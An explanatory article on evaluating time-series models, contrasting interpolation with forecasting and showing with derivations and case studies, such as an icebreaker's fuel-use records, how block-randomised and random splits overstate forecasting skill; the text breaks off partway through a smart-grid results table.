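# Forecasting versus interpolation in the evaluation of time-series models: why block-randomised splits overstate skill

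## Predicting the future and filling gaps in a known record

A time series is a record of one quantity over time, such as the temperature of a reservoir each noon or the electricity demand of a city each hour. A time-series model is a rule, fitted to such a record, that estimates the quantity at times that have no measurement. To evaluate a model, analysts fit it to part of the record (the training data) and compare its estimates for the rest (the test data) with the measured values.

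If the test period has training data before and after it, the score measures how well the model fills a gap in a known record. If the test period comes after all the training data, the score measures how well the model predicts the future. A model can fill gaps very well but predict the future badly, and a reader cannot tell from the score alone which task was tested.

### One year of readings, split three ways

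Suppose a probe records the water temperature of a reservoir once a day for a year, and an analyst wants to set aside about a fifth of the 365 readings for testing.

In a *random-point split*, the analyst assigns each day to training or test at random. If 16 August lands in the test set, there is about a 64% chance that 15 and 17 August are both in training, and about a 96% chance that at least one is. Water temperature seldom changes much from one day to the next, so a model can get close to the right answer by averaging the neighbouring days, without representing why reservoirs warm and cool.

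A *block-randomised split* cuts the record into contiguous blocks and assigns each block at random to the training or test set. If the one-week block from 13 to 19 August goes into the test set, the training readings nearest to 16 August are from 12 and 20 August, provided the weeks on either side went to training. This is stricter than drawing single days in one respect, because it removes the adjacent days from the training data. But the training data still include late August and most of the autumn after it.

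A *chronological split* cuts the record at a date, so that all training data precede all test data. Here the analyst trains on the 292 days from 1 January to 19 October and tests on the remaining 73. For 16 November, the latest training reading is four weeks old, and the training data include nothing from November or December. If the reservoir behaves differently as winter sets in, the fitted model cannot reflect the change. Anyone who had installed the model on 20 October would have faced the same difficulty. One year is a short record for such a test, and several winters would be better.

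### The distinction

*Interpolation* means predicting values in a period that has training data both before and after it, while *forecasting* means predicting values in a period that has training data only before it. The distinction does not depend on the type of model or the size of the test set. Holding out random weeks instead of random days makes the gaps longer but still leaves training data on both sides of them, so the model can use later data that would not be available in a forecast.

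A block-randomised split occasionally produces a forecast by chance. If the last week of December lands in the test set, no training data follow it. With ten test weeks out of 52, this happens less than one time in five, and even then, averaging that week's errors with those from the other nine obscures them.

Forecasting and filling gaps are both legitimate tasks. If the probe fails for a week in August and the operator needs the missing values for an annual report, the readings from late August are available and should be used. Withholding random weeks is a fair test of that task, but it is a mistake to report the resulting score as evidence of how the model will do next month. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) includes among the standard objections to random splits that they turn forecasting into filling in missing values. *Time-Aware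 Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about one-second records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker, where a random split measures interpolation within conditions the training data already cover. Armstrong (2001) had earlier written in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* that one should ideally evaluate a method in the situations in which people will use it.

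### Terms for describing a forecast

Hewamalage and colleagues write a forecast as

$$\hat{y}_{t+h} = g(X_t, \theta)$$

Here $t$ is the *forecast origin*, the moment someone makes the forecast, and $h$ is the *horizon*, how far after the origin the predicted value lies. $X_t$ is all the information available by time $t$, which can include facts already known about the future, such as the calendar. The function $g$ is the model and $\theta$ its fitted parameters.

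The equation separates the forecast origin from the end of the training data, which a date cut alone does not. If the operator of the reservoir wants the next day's temperature, the forecast for 16 November has its origin on 15 November and a horizon of one day. The model may then use the reading of 15 November as an input, even though its parameters come from data that stop on 19 October. If the operator wants a value four weeks ahead, the origin is 19 October and the model may not use any later data. These are very different tests on the same split, and the second is usually much harder.

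A single test period can also mislead, because an outlier or a sudden shift in level may let a poor model beat a better one (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). *Rolling-origin evaluation* addresses this by repeating a chronological test at several successive forecast origins. Some tests also leave out a *buffer*, a stretch of data between training and test, so that the two do not touch or share windows. Without it, a model that takes the last seven readings as input would use readings from the training period on the first days of the test.

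*Autocorrelation* at a lag of $k$ steps is the correlation between a series' values $y_t$ and its earlier values $y_{t-k}$. For the reservoir, it is high at a lag of one day and lower at a lag of one month. The icebreaker's records have one reading a second, and Chittamuru and colleagues describe the correlation between consecutive readings as near-perfect. A random-point split therefore leaves almost every test reading with a near-copy in the training data.

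A series is *stationary* if its statistical properties do not change over time. Hewamalage and colleagues use a strict version, in which the joint distribution of any run of consecutive values is the same wherever the run begins. The reservoir series is not stationary, because July is warmer than January. *Drift* is a change over time in the data or in the relation between inputs and target. Algae growing on the probe could slowly push its readings upwards, which is drift in the data. If the dam's managers start releasing water from a different depth, the same weather will go with a different temperature, which is drift in the relation. A *regime* is a period during which the system behaves in one consistent way. Open water and ice cover are different regimes for the reservoir, as are free steaming and icebreaking for a ship. A date cut may put a regime into the test period that the training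 period lacks, whereas random assignment tends to spread every long regime over both.

*Leakage* is the use, in training or in building the model's inputs, of information that would not be available at the forecast origin. It is easy to miss. If the analyst subtracts the mean of all 365 readings before splitting the record in October, the training data contain information from November and December. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a next-day forecasting model whose inputs include summary statistics for the whole current day, so nobody can run it before midnight. Staff who work from nine to five would have to run it the next morning, which makes it a same-day model for them.

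The definition also determines whether a random split causes leakage. Training on readings from 20 August is not leakage when the task is to reconstruct a lost week in August, because that task has no forecast origin, but it is leakage if the score is presented as that of a forecast made on 12 August.

### Scores

Write $e_i$ for the error on the $i$-th of $n$ test values, meaning the measured value minus the prediction. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is

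$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_n^2}{n}}$$

The root-mean-square error has the same units as the quantity being estimated, here degrees Celsius. Because the errors are squared, one error of 4 °C counts as much as sixteen errors of 1 °C.

The coefficient of determination sets the squared errors against the spread of the test values around their own mean $\bar{y}$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{s_y^2}$$

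Here $s_y^2$ is the variance of the test values, which is the average of their squared distances from $\bar{y}$. A perfect model scores 1, a flat line at $\bar{y}$ scores 0, and scores have no lower limit. In tests by Chittamuru and colleagues, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) scored −0.36 on a later stretch of the icebreaker's records, so its squared error was 36% larger than that of a flat line at the period's average.

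$R^2$ depends on how varied the test data are as well as on the size of the errors. Suppose the reservoir model has an RMSE of 1 °C under both a random and a chronological split. If the randomly chosen days have a standard deviation of 6 °C, because they come from all seasons, $R^2$ is 0.97. If the readings in the chronological test period, late October to December, have a standard deviation of 3 °C, $R^2$ is 0.89. A fall in $R^2$ between two splits can therefore come partly from a less varied test period, which is a good reason to report the RMSE as well.

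Neither number shows whether the model was worth building. For that one needs a *baseline*, a simple forecast to beat, such as the last value (forecasters call this persistence, or the naïve forecast), the value one season ago or the long-run average. The last value can be a formidable opponent. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous one plus unpredictable noise, then no method can truly beat it, and Hewamalage and colleagues name stock prices, wind speed and wind power as series that come close. The *skill score* puts the comparison into one number:

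$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

$E$ is the analyst's chosen error measure, computed on the same test values for the model and the baseline. A skill of zero means the model is no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means it is worse. If the reservoir model has an RMSE of 1.2 °C and persistence has 1.5 °C, the skill is 0.20. With mean squared error instead of RMSE, the same forecasts give 0.36, so anyone reporting a skill score needs to state the error measure. $R^2$ has the same form, with squared error as the measure, but its baseline is the mean of the test period, which is not known at the forecast origin.

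Skill scores also need to be reported with their forecast horizon, because skill can vary with it. *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026) compares a model of airborne particle pollution with persistence, which repeats the last value, at each horizon from one step to seven. In its rolling-origin test, the model was worse than persistence at one step, with a mean skill of −0.192, and somewhat better at five to seven steps, with mean skill between 0.067 and 0.137.

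### Where the two habits came from

Forecasters have long tested on the end of the series. According to Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, the earliest non-trivial study of forecast accuracy was probably David Reid's doctoral work at Nottingham in 1969. Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared methods on 111 series in 1979 and found that simple ones beat elaborate statistical models. The Royal Statistical Society received this result poorly, and one discussant suspected that the analysts lacked skill. Makridakis replied with an open competition, which tested 24 methods on up to 1,001 series and gave them only the past of each series to work from. *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports the results, which largely confirmed the earlier finding. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) later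 called it a faulty assumption that the model that best fits the available data will also forecast best beyond them. Rolling origins go back at least to a 1972 paper by Armstrong and Grohman, but Tashman (2000) still complained that researchers had not formally analysed how to set up such tests.

Cross-validation was first developed in fields where observations had no particular order. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (Lei, 2025) traces sample splitting to Larson in 1931, who saw that a regression equation looks better on the data used to derive it than on other data. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) credits Mosier, another early writer on psychological measurement, with the version that uses two halves, and Stone and Geisser formalised the general method in the mid-1970s. In its usual form, the analyst shuffles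 the data into $k$ parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the others, so every observation is used for both training and testing. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) explains that the held-out part can stand in for new data when the observations are independent and come from the same distribution. Different people's answers to a questionnaire roughly meet this condition, but successive water temperatures do not.

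Shuffled cross-validation became standard in machine learning for classification and regression, and many people who now build forecasting models learned it there. Christoph Bergmeir, in the survey *Forecasting* (2020), explains that forecasters hesitated to adopt it because time series are often non-stationary and serially dependent, many forecasting methods cannot handle gaps in the record, and no one in practice forecasts earlier values from later ones. However, testing on the end of the series uses the data less fully, and cross-validation estimates forecasting error well under some conditions. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, call the two families of methods "out-of-sample" and "cross-validation". The name "out-of-sample" can mislead, because a randomly drawn test block is also outside the training sample.

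The documentation for `TimeSeriesSplit`, in Python's scikit-learn library, requires later test data in each split and describes shuffling as inappropriate. Studies do not always follow this guidance. Chittamuru and colleagues' review of ship-fuel studies includes one of an oil tanker, with 378,468 readings taken one second apart over 4.38 days. That study used ten random 70:30 splits and tenfold cross-validation to validate its models, and reported an $R^2$ of 0.9977.

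## Why randomly assigned blocks are easier to predict than the future

Random assignment makes test data easier to predict in three ways. It puts near-copies of the test readings into the training data. It leaves training readings on both sides of each test period, so a model can interpolate slow changes in level, season and wear. And it spreads every long regime over both sets, so the test data contain few conditions that the training data lack. Cutting the record into blocks removes the near-copies, except at block edges. But the later readings and regimes stay in the training data, and how much they help depends on how the series behaves.

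### Near-copies

Suppose an analyst assigns each block to the test set with a probability of 20%, independently of the others. A test block in the interior of the record then has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of having training data on both sides and a 96% chance (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) of having it on at least one side. These probabilities are the same as for a single day in the reservoir example because they don't depend on block length. However, the share of test readings directly next to a training reading falls from 96% with single days to about 5% with 30-day blocks, where only the first and last days of a block can be next to one.

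How long a block of 30 readings lasts depends on the sampling rate. On the icebreaker, with one reading a second, it lasts half a minute, and the ship is doing much the same thing throughout. Chittamuru and colleagues point out that the problem grows with the sampling rate and affects daily ship reports comparatively little. A wide enough buffer around each block separates the readings at its edges from those in neighbouring blocks.

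Blocks are an effective remedy for near-copies. *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure* (Roberts, Bahn and colleagues, 2017) reports simulations and case studies on ecological data in which random cross-validation underestimated the errors, even for models designed to allow for dependence. Blocked cross-validation gave estimates closer to the true errors.

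*Sequence Interpolation Overfitting* (Dramko, 2025) uses the example of four years of a stock's daily closing prices, where a model can score well under a random split by averaging neighbouring days. Dramko recommends holding out one continuous stretch of data instead, so that the test data should give a realistic guide to performance. This works if the stretch comes from the end of the record. For a series like a stock price, a stretch from the middle is much easier to predict, because the training data still include the prices on both sides.

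### What the later readings are worth

A random walk shows how much. Let $s^2$ be the variance of each step, and take a test block of $L$ readings with a training reading immediately before it and another immediately after it. The best prediction is a straight line between those two readings. At the $i$-th reading of the block, the variance of its error is

$$s^2\,\frac{i\,(L+1-i)}{L+1}$$

This is small near both ends of the block and largest in the middle. Its average over the block is $\frac{L+2}{6}s^2$.

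A forecast of the same block from its start can use only the reading before it, and the best forecast repeats that value. The error variance grows by $s^2$ with every step, so it is $i\,s^2$ at the $i$-th reading and averages $\frac{L+1}{2}s^2$ over the block's $L$ readings.

For a block of 30 readings, the error variance averages 5.3 times $s^2$ for the straight line and 15.5 times $s^2$ for the forecast. The difference is far greater on the last day of the block, where the straight line has an error variance of just under $s^2$, because the next day's value is in the training data, and the forecast has one of 30 times $s^2$.

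Forecasting becomes harder relative to interpolation as the block gets longer. For a block of $L$ readings, the ratio of the average forecast error variance to the average interpolation error variance is $3(L+1)/(L+2)$, which is 2 for a single reading and approaches 3 for long blocks. Both errors grow with block length, but in long blocks the forecast still has about three times the error variance, or 1.7 times the RMSE.

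The ratio can be higher than three. If the slope of the series, rather than its level, follows a random walk, and noise-free readings on both sides fix the value and slope at each end, the ratio for long blocks is 35.

The same formulas show why a block-randomised split can look strict. For a single missing day with both neighbours in training, the error variance is half of $s^2$. Moving from single days to 30-day blocks raises it more than tenfold. An analyst who sees the score fall that far may well believe that the test now resembles forecasting, but the error variance is still only a third of what it would be in forecasting.

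A random split leaves some gaps longer than one block, because neighbouring blocks sometimes both go into the test set. With 20% of blocks in the test set, the average test reading lies in a gap 1.5 blocks long, and the average error variance rises from 5.3 to 7.8 times $s^2$. If a date cut instead reserves the last 300 days of a 1,500-day record for testing, forecasts all made at the cut have an average error variance of about 150 times $s^2$. Most of that increase comes from the longer horizon. To isolate the value of the later readings, one has to keep the horizon at 30 days by making a new forecast every 30 days, which gives the average error variance of 15.5 times $s^2$ above.

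### Series that return to their average

A random walk never settles. Many series do, and for them the advantage of later readings fades as blocks get longer. The simplest case is a first-order autoregression,

$$X_t = f X_{t-1} + e_t$$

where $X_t$ is the distance from the long-run average, $f$ is a coefficient between −1 and 1, and $e_t$ is an unpredictable shock with variance $s^2$. The variance of the series itself is $s^2/(1-f^2)$, and no sensible prediction needs to have a larger error variance than that, because one can always predict the average.

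Kasahara, Pourahmadi and Inoue (2007), in *Applications of a finite-dimensional duality principle to some prediction problems*, bring together the classical results on such errors. They consider one unknown value, the whole of the past before it, and the $n$ values after it. For the best linear predictor, the error variance is

$$\frac{1}{a_0^2 + a_1^2 + \dots + a_n^2}$$

where the $a$'s are the weights that turn the series back into its shocks, scaled to a variance of one. A first-order autoregression has only two such weights that are not zero, $a_0 = 1/s$ and $a_1 = -f/s$. With no later value, which is a one-step forecast, the error variance is $s^2$. With one later value it is $s^2/(1+f^2)$, and further later values add nothing. If $f$ is 0.9, the single later neighbour cuts the error variance to 0.55 times $s^2$.

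Kolmogorov found the formula for a value missing from an otherwise complete record in 1941. The case where only some later values are known was still listed as an open problem in 1967, and Nakazi solved it in 1984. In the older formulas, the one-step forecast error is the geometric mean of the series' spectral density (a function that describes how its variance divides between slow and fast fluctuations), and the error for a single missing value is the harmonic mean of the same function. A harmonic mean is never larger than a geometric mean, so for any stationary series that these formulas cover, filling a one-reading gap is never harder than forecasting the next reading. The two are equally hard only if the series has no autocorrelation.

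*Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) describes interpolation and forecasting as a matter of degree, in which a one-step forecast is closer to interpolation than a two-step forecast is, and filling in a missing value is closer still. In the autoregression with $f = 0.9$, the error variance rises in the same order, from $0.55s^2$ for the missing value to $s^2$ for the one-step forecast and $1.81s^2$ for the two-step forecast.

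For longer blocks, the average error variances work out as follows, in multiples of $s^2$:

| Readings in the block | Random walk, both ends in training | Random walk, forecast | Ratio | Autoregression ($f$ = 0.9), both ends in training | Autoregression, forecast | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.67 | 1.59 | 2.79 | 1.76 |
| 30 | 5.3 | 15.5 | 2.91 | 3.78 | 4.52 | 1.19 |
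| 90 | 15.3 | 45.5 | 2.97 | 4.76 | 5.01 | 1.05 |
| 365 | 61.2 | 183.0 | 2.99 | 5.14 | 5.20 | 1.01 |

In the autoregression, the correlation between readings 30 steps apart is only 0.04. The readings at either end of a long block therefore help very little in predicting its middle, and both the interpolation and the forecast are close to the long-run average there. Both errors approach the variance of the series, 5.26 times $s^2$, so the difference between them shrinks towards zero.

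Real records often mix the two kinds of behaviour. A ship's fuel use varies with the waves over minutes, while growth on the hull builds up over months. A held-out block of a few days is long enough that the readings around it reveal little about the wave effects, but it is far too short for hull growth, because readings from the following week show almost exactly how fouled the hull was.

### Regimes that the training data already include

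Now suppose the process that generates the series changes partway through. We have 1,000 daily temperature readings from the reservoir, with the seasonal cycle subtracted, and they scatter independently around their mean with a standard deviation of 1 °C. The mean is constant until day 801, when the dam's managers start releasing water from a different depth and the mean drops by 3 °C.

If the analyst holds out a random 20% of the 20-day blocks, about 160 of the 200 readings after the change go into training. The chance that all ten blocks after the change land in the test set is about one in ten million. If the analyst instead trains on the first 80% of the record, the training set contains no readings from after the change.

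Consider three simple models. One fits a separate level to each stretch of the record, and after a date cut continues with the last level it fitted. Another predicts the average of all the training data. The third repeats the previous day's reading, which it receives every day during the test as well. Their expected RMSEs are:

| Model | Random blocks | Date cut at the change |
|---|---|---|
| Separate level for each stretch | 1.00 °C | 3.16 °C |
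| One average | 1.56 °C | 3.16 °C |
| Previous day's reading | 1.42 °C | 1.43 °C |

With random blocks, the model with separate levels is clearly the best, and its only error is the daily scatter. After the date cut, it is no better than the single average, and repeating yesterday's reading beats both by a wide margin. Random assignment helps even the single average, which is about as inflexible as a model can be, because the training data then include some of the colder readings.

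The example puts the date cut at somewhat of a disadvantage because the change falls exactly where the record is cut. If the managers had acted on day 500, both splits would have put plenty of readings from each regime into training, and the scores would have been close. The example is also limited evidence because it contains only one change. Whether 3.16 °C fairly represents future error depends on how often such changes happen and how soon anyone would refit the model afterwards.

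Blocks can also make the test harder than intended. Roberts and colleagues warn that they may hold out whole ranges of conditions, forcing the model to extrapolate when the analyst wanted to measure interpolation. This is mainly a danger with a few long blocks. If an analyst cuts one year into four seasons and holds out the summer, the test is severe, but it isn't a forecast because the model also trains on data from the following autumn.

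### How the information reaches a model

Training data from after the test period helps a model only if it can affect the model's predictions for that period.

Including the date as an input is the most direct way for a model to benefit from randomly assigned blocks. A decision tree can divide the record into short intervals and predict the average training value in each. For a held-out week in mid-August, it predicts roughly the average of early and late August. If the test period instead follows all the training data, every test date falls after the tree's last division, so the tree treats those dates alike.

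Removing the date does not solve this problem, because any slowly changing input can serve as a rough calendar. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts annual antelope counts from rainfall. Rainfall may affect the population, but so do unmeasured factors. If those factors also change slowly, and happen to rise and fall with rainfall during the years of the record, the model will attribute their effect to rainfall. Its predictions will remain good while the coincidence lasts, including for years held out at random from the same record, but may fail completely afterwards. A ship's draft, which is how deep the hull sits in the water, changes only between port calls and so can identify individual voyages. Draft was among the three most influential inputs to the icebreaker's tree models, yet it stayed constant throughout the later test period.

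A model can also find neighbouring readings through the ordinary inputs. Two readings taken a second apart on a ship have almost the same speed, heading, wind and waves. If individual readings are split at random, a method that looks up the most similar training examples will usually find the adjacent seconds, even if time is not an input. If blocks are split at random, the closest examples are a little further away in time, in another hour of the same voyage with the same weather.

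Finally, later data influence the fitted parameters, even in a model that memorises nothing. A trend line fitted to readings on both sides of a gap will pass close to the readings inside it. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2019) shows this for generalised least squares, a form of linear regression that estimates only the average relation between inputs and target. Its predictions do not draw directly on what neighbouring observations have in common, but its coefficients still reflect part of what the training and held-out observations share.

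Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, simulated series of 200 values from six processes, some with trends and some with autocorrelation, and always fitted a model of the correct form. Leaving out one value at a time and training on all the others overstated the models' skill at one-step forecasts for every process except the constant one, and did so most for series with a trend.

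They then fitted an autoregression on the four previous years to the water level of Lake Huron, measured once a year from 1875 to 1972. Their score is the sum of the log probability densities the model assigned to the observed values, so higher is better. It was −88.9 when they left out single years and −93.5 for true one-step forecasts, a difference in density of about 6% per year over the 78 years they forecast. For the date of the cherry blossom in Kyoto, with 727 forecasts, the scores were −2340.3 and −2345.7, a difference of less than 1% per year. These differences are small, and time order may not account for all of them. The earliest Lake Huron forecasts come from a model fitted to only 20 years of data, whereas leaving out a single year always leaves 97 for training.

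Spreading the training data over the whole record produces a better model of that record, which is part of the appeal of random assignment. *Prediction-powered inference for time series across space* (2026) demonstrates a trade-off using a simulated autoregression with a coefficient of 0.95. Of 1,000 readings with known targets, 100 are used to fit a predictor and 900 to estimate its bias. Fitting to every tenth reading gives a less biased predictor than fitting to 100 in a row, but a poorer estimate of the remaining bias, because each fitting reading is within a few steps of readings used to estimate the bias and shares most of their ups and downs.

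### Why flexible models gain most

Rabinowicz and Rosset give a general condition for when cross-validation misleads. Autocorrelation alone is not enough. Cross-validation is too optimistic if the training folds carry more information about the held-out value than the real training data will carry about the value one eventually wants to predict. For squared error, the shortfall is

$$\text{error in use} - \text{cross-validated error} = 2\left[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{cv}},\, y_{\text{cv}}) - \operatorname{Cov}(\hat y_{\text{use}},\, y_{\text{use}})\right]$$

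Each covariance measures how closely the predictions follow fluctuations in the target that the inputs don't explain. The first is for held-out values and the second is for values predicted in real use. Rabinowicz and Rosset derived the formula for models whose predictions are weighted sums of the training values. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) extended it to any model, including deep neural networks, and to many other measures of error.

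The derivation assumes that inputs and targets have the same distribution in testing as when the model is used. It therefore accounts for training readings that nearly duplicate test readings or fall on both sides of a test block, but not for a change in regime. Rabinowicz and Rosset leave prediction beyond the time range of the data to further research.

The formula also shows how a model's flexibility affects the overstatement. A model that always predicts the long-run average does not follow the fluctuations, so its first covariance is practically zero and its skill is not overstated. A model that copies the nearest training reading is at the other extreme. For the autoregression with $f$ at 0.9, its $R^2$ is about 0.80 when the adjacent reading is in training and about −0.05 over a 30-reading block with training data on both sides. It falls to about −0.43 when the model forecasts those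 30 readings using only data from before the block, and it approaches −1 for the distant future. The long-run average scores about zero in all four cases.

The values are negative, meaning worse than predicting the average, because a copied reading includes its own random deviation from the average. When that deviation is unrelated to the target, it adds to the error. Something similar may explain why the icebreaker's random forest scored below zero on the later stretch.

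Most flexible models lie somewhere between these extremes, depending on their settings. A deep tree with few readings in each leaf comes close to copying, while a shallow one averages over many readings. If the analyst chooses the depth by its score on randomly assigned data, the deep tree has an advantage that it will not have in use. Chittamuru and colleagues make this point about models that can memorise local structure, which random assignment places on both sides of the split. Roberts and colleagues likewise warn that dependence between training and test data leads analysts to select models that are too complex.

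Tree-based models are also limited in forecasting because their predictions are averages of training values, or sums of such averages. A random forest can never predict a value outside the range of its training data. A linear model can extend a trend beyond that range, but may extend it too far. Random blocks seldom reveal either weakness, because the training data usually include some readings from the highest and lowest stretches of the record.

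A model that uses only recent readings as inputs gains much less from random assignment. It receives the actual previous values in either kind of test, so later data can affect its predictions mainly through its coefficients. A few coefficients estimated from thousands of readings hardly depend on which fifth of the record the analyst held out. For a one-step forecast of a random walk, the error variance is $s^2$ under both splits. A theorem shows that ordinary cross-validation can be adequate for autoregressive models under certain conditions. A large neural network with the same inputs can memorise more of its training data, which is a particular problem under a random-point split because each test value also appears as an input in the training examples that follow it.

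This difference can mislead anyone comparing the two kinds of model. Suppose we want to predict a random walk 30 days ahead. A model that uses only the reading from 30 days earlier has an error variance of $30s^2$ under any split. A model that predicts from the date can interpolate linearly across each gap, and with random 30-day blocks its error variance averages between $5s^2$ and $8s^2$. It would therefore look far better under the block-randomised split. But if it were refitted every day and used to predict 30 days ahead, its error variance would also be at least $30s^2$.

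## How large the overstatement is in operational records

On data from the Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker, a random forest had an R² of 0.99 when Chittamuru and colleagues tested it on randomly chosen readings. When they tested it on the last fifth of the record, the R² was −0.36, which is worse than predicting the mean every time. Other records show smaller differences, and in a few the choice of split hardly mattered.

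Most published comparisons are between a random-point split and one that holds out a later period or an event. The second split removes both the near-copies of the test points and the surrounding data from training, so the comparison gives little evidence about block-randomised splits. Of the operational records below, only the icebreaker's and a set of smart-grid recordings have scores for random points, contiguous blocks and later periods.

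### An icebreaker's fuel use

The ship, the CCGS Sir Wilfrid Laurier, got new engines in 2024, and the study uses only readings taken after the refit, from August 2024 to June 2025. From 26 million one-second readings, Chittamuru and colleagues kept the 3.88 million (45 days' worth) in which the ship was cruising steadily at seven knots or more. This filter removed manoeuvring, docking and work in ice, so the record is steadier than the ship's normal operation.

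The models estimate the fuel flow of the three main engines, in litres per hour, from the ship's speed, the wind, the waves, the draft and the trim (the difference in draft between bow and stern). They receive no past fuel readings, and each estimate is for the same moment as its inputs. The chronological test therefore shows whether a relation fitted to the earlier months still holds in the later ones.

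Four of the six models are linear: ordinary linear regression, and three variants called ridge, lasso and elastic net that penalise large coefficients. The other two are a random forest and XGBoost, which adds decision trees one at a time and fits each to the errors left by the trees before it. As a baseline, the study also fits a formula from ship physics with only three coefficients:

$$\text{fuel flow} = 0.2184\,v^3 + 402.97\,d - 2118.97$$

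Here $v$ is the speed in knots and $d$ is the mean draft in metres. Speed is cubed because resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, and power is resistance times speed. At 12 knots and a draft of 6 metres, the formula gives about 676 litres per hour.

With default settings, and with GPS speed as the only speed signal, the results were:

| Model | R², random points | RMSE (L/h), random points | R², last fifth | RMSE (L/h), last fifth |
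|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | 17.4 | −0.36 | 187.8 |
| XGBoost | 0.98 | 23.1 | −0.10 | 169.0 |
| Linear regression | 0.80 | 77.2 | 0.84 | 65.0 |
| Ridge | 0.80 | 77.2 | 0.84 | 65.0 |
| Lasso | 0.79 | 79.1 | 0.82 | 68.4 |
| Elastic net | 0.71 | 92.8 | 0.72 | 85.8 |
| Physics formula | not tested | not tested | 0.71 | 86.1 |

The random forest's RMSE was almost eleven times as large on the last fifth of the data as on the random test set. The share of its predictions within 15% of the measured fuel flow fell from 99.9% to 58%. A less varied test period explains almost none of this, because the R² and RMSE figures imply that the fuel flow had a standard deviation of about 172 litres per hour in the random test set and 161 in the last fifth.

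The linear models did better on the later stretch than on random readings, so the random split understated their skill. The later stretch seems to have been somewhat easier for simple models, since even the physics formula had a slightly smaller error there than on its own training data. On this one record, the random split overstated the skill of some models and understated that of others, and it ranked them in nearly the reverse of their order on the later stretch.

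Two routine checks would not have caught the problem. The first is repeating the random split, which Chittamuru and colleagues did with ten random seeds. Each model's RMSE varied by less than 0.1 litres per hour. With more than 700,000 test readings, each split gave a very precise measurement, but all ten measured interpolation. The second check is comparing training and test errors, because a large gap usually indicates overfitting. Under the random split, XGBoost's training and test RMSEs were almost equal, at 23.0 and 23.1.

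Next, the study tuned the models' settings on the first 80% of the record and scored them again on the same last fifth. Tuning improved the tree models, but they still had larger errors than the others. Linear regression and ridge still had the lowest RMSE, at 65, followed by lasso and elastic net at 67 to 72 and the physics formula at 86. XGBoost scored between 90 and 161, depending on the tuning method, and the random forest between 114 and 128. Someone choosing by the random split would have installed the random forest, even though a formula with three coefficients was considerably more accurate on this test.

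The choice of inputs can also overstate skill. GPS measures speed over the ground, which a planner can set before the ship leaves port. But a ship's resistance depends on its speed through the water, which differs when there is a current and can only be measured on board. With speed through water as an input, 89.6% of Ridge's predictions were within 15% of the measured value, compared with 82.5% when it had only speed over ground. For a forecast made before departure, the higher figure depends on leakage. Even the lower figure is probably slightly too high, because the wave data come from a reconstruction of past weather, and a planner would have only a weather forecast.

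XGBoost also forecast better when it had speed through water as well as GPS speed. With both signals, its best tuned version had an RMSE of 62 on the last fifth, close to ridge's 58. Its poor result with GPS speed alone therefore does not prove that boosted trees cannot forecast fuel use. Chittamuru and colleagues suspect that the data covered too narrow a range of conditions, and think that more ships and seasons might reduce or reverse the gap between the two models. The study covers one ship over eleven months and has one final test period.

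### Blocks instead of single readings

Chittamuru and colleagues also cut the first 80% of the icebreaker's record into five contiguous blocks and tested on each in turn after training on the other four. The three middle blocks have training data on both sides, as in a block-randomised split, although they did not draw the blocks at random. In separate forward tests, every test stretch came after all of its training data. The table gives the average RMSE in litres per hour, with GPS speed only. The last column shows how the models tuned on blocks did on the final fifth of the record.

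| Model | Contiguous blocks | Forward tests | Final fifth, tuned on blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics formula | 96.2 | 94.1 | 86.1 |
| Lasso | 94.7 | 100.8 | 70.1 |
| Elastic net | 96.3 | 103.9 | 67.8 |
| Ridge | 98.2 | 109.8 | 65.1 |
| XGBoost | 104.2 | 109.8 | 161.4 |
| Random forest | 110.6 | 113.7 | 113.6 |

Testing on blocks instead of random points raised the random forest's RMSE from 17 to 111 litres per hour. The two tests used different settings, but the study chose the block settings because they performed well on blocks, so they are unlikely to explain a sixfold increase. Switching from blocks to forward tests raised RMSE by only another 3% for the random forest, 5% for XGBoost and 12% for ridge. These increases are small compared with the variation between test stretches, which had a standard deviation of about 10 to 20 litres per hour. The forward tests also had less training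 data on average.

On this record, near-copies account for almost all of the trees' inflated score, and the benefit of having later data in training is too small to measure reliably. However, the blocks were long, each holding about a week of cruising spread over nearly two months of calendar time on average. The trees would probably have looked much better with hour-long blocks, which leave the rest of the same voyage in training.

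The forward tests also predicted performance in the final period no better than the blocks did, and both greatly overestimated ridge's error. Neither was consistently better for tuning. Across the six combinations of two tree models and three sets of speed inputs, each tuning method gave the better final-period result three times. Forward tests did much better for XGBoost with GPS speed, which had a final-period RMSE of 90 after tuning on them and 161 after tuning on blocks.

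The smart-grid recordings suggest the opposite. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, use a public dataset that pairs network traffic with electrical measurements. They cut it into 1,529 half-second windows and train a random forest to label each window as normal operation or one of five kinds of attack. Because this is classification, they use a different score, macro-F1, which is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the six classes. F1 combines the share of a class's windows that the model finds with the share of its labels for that class that are right. A perfect classifier scores 1.

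| Test | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled windows, five folds | 0.96 ± 0.01 |
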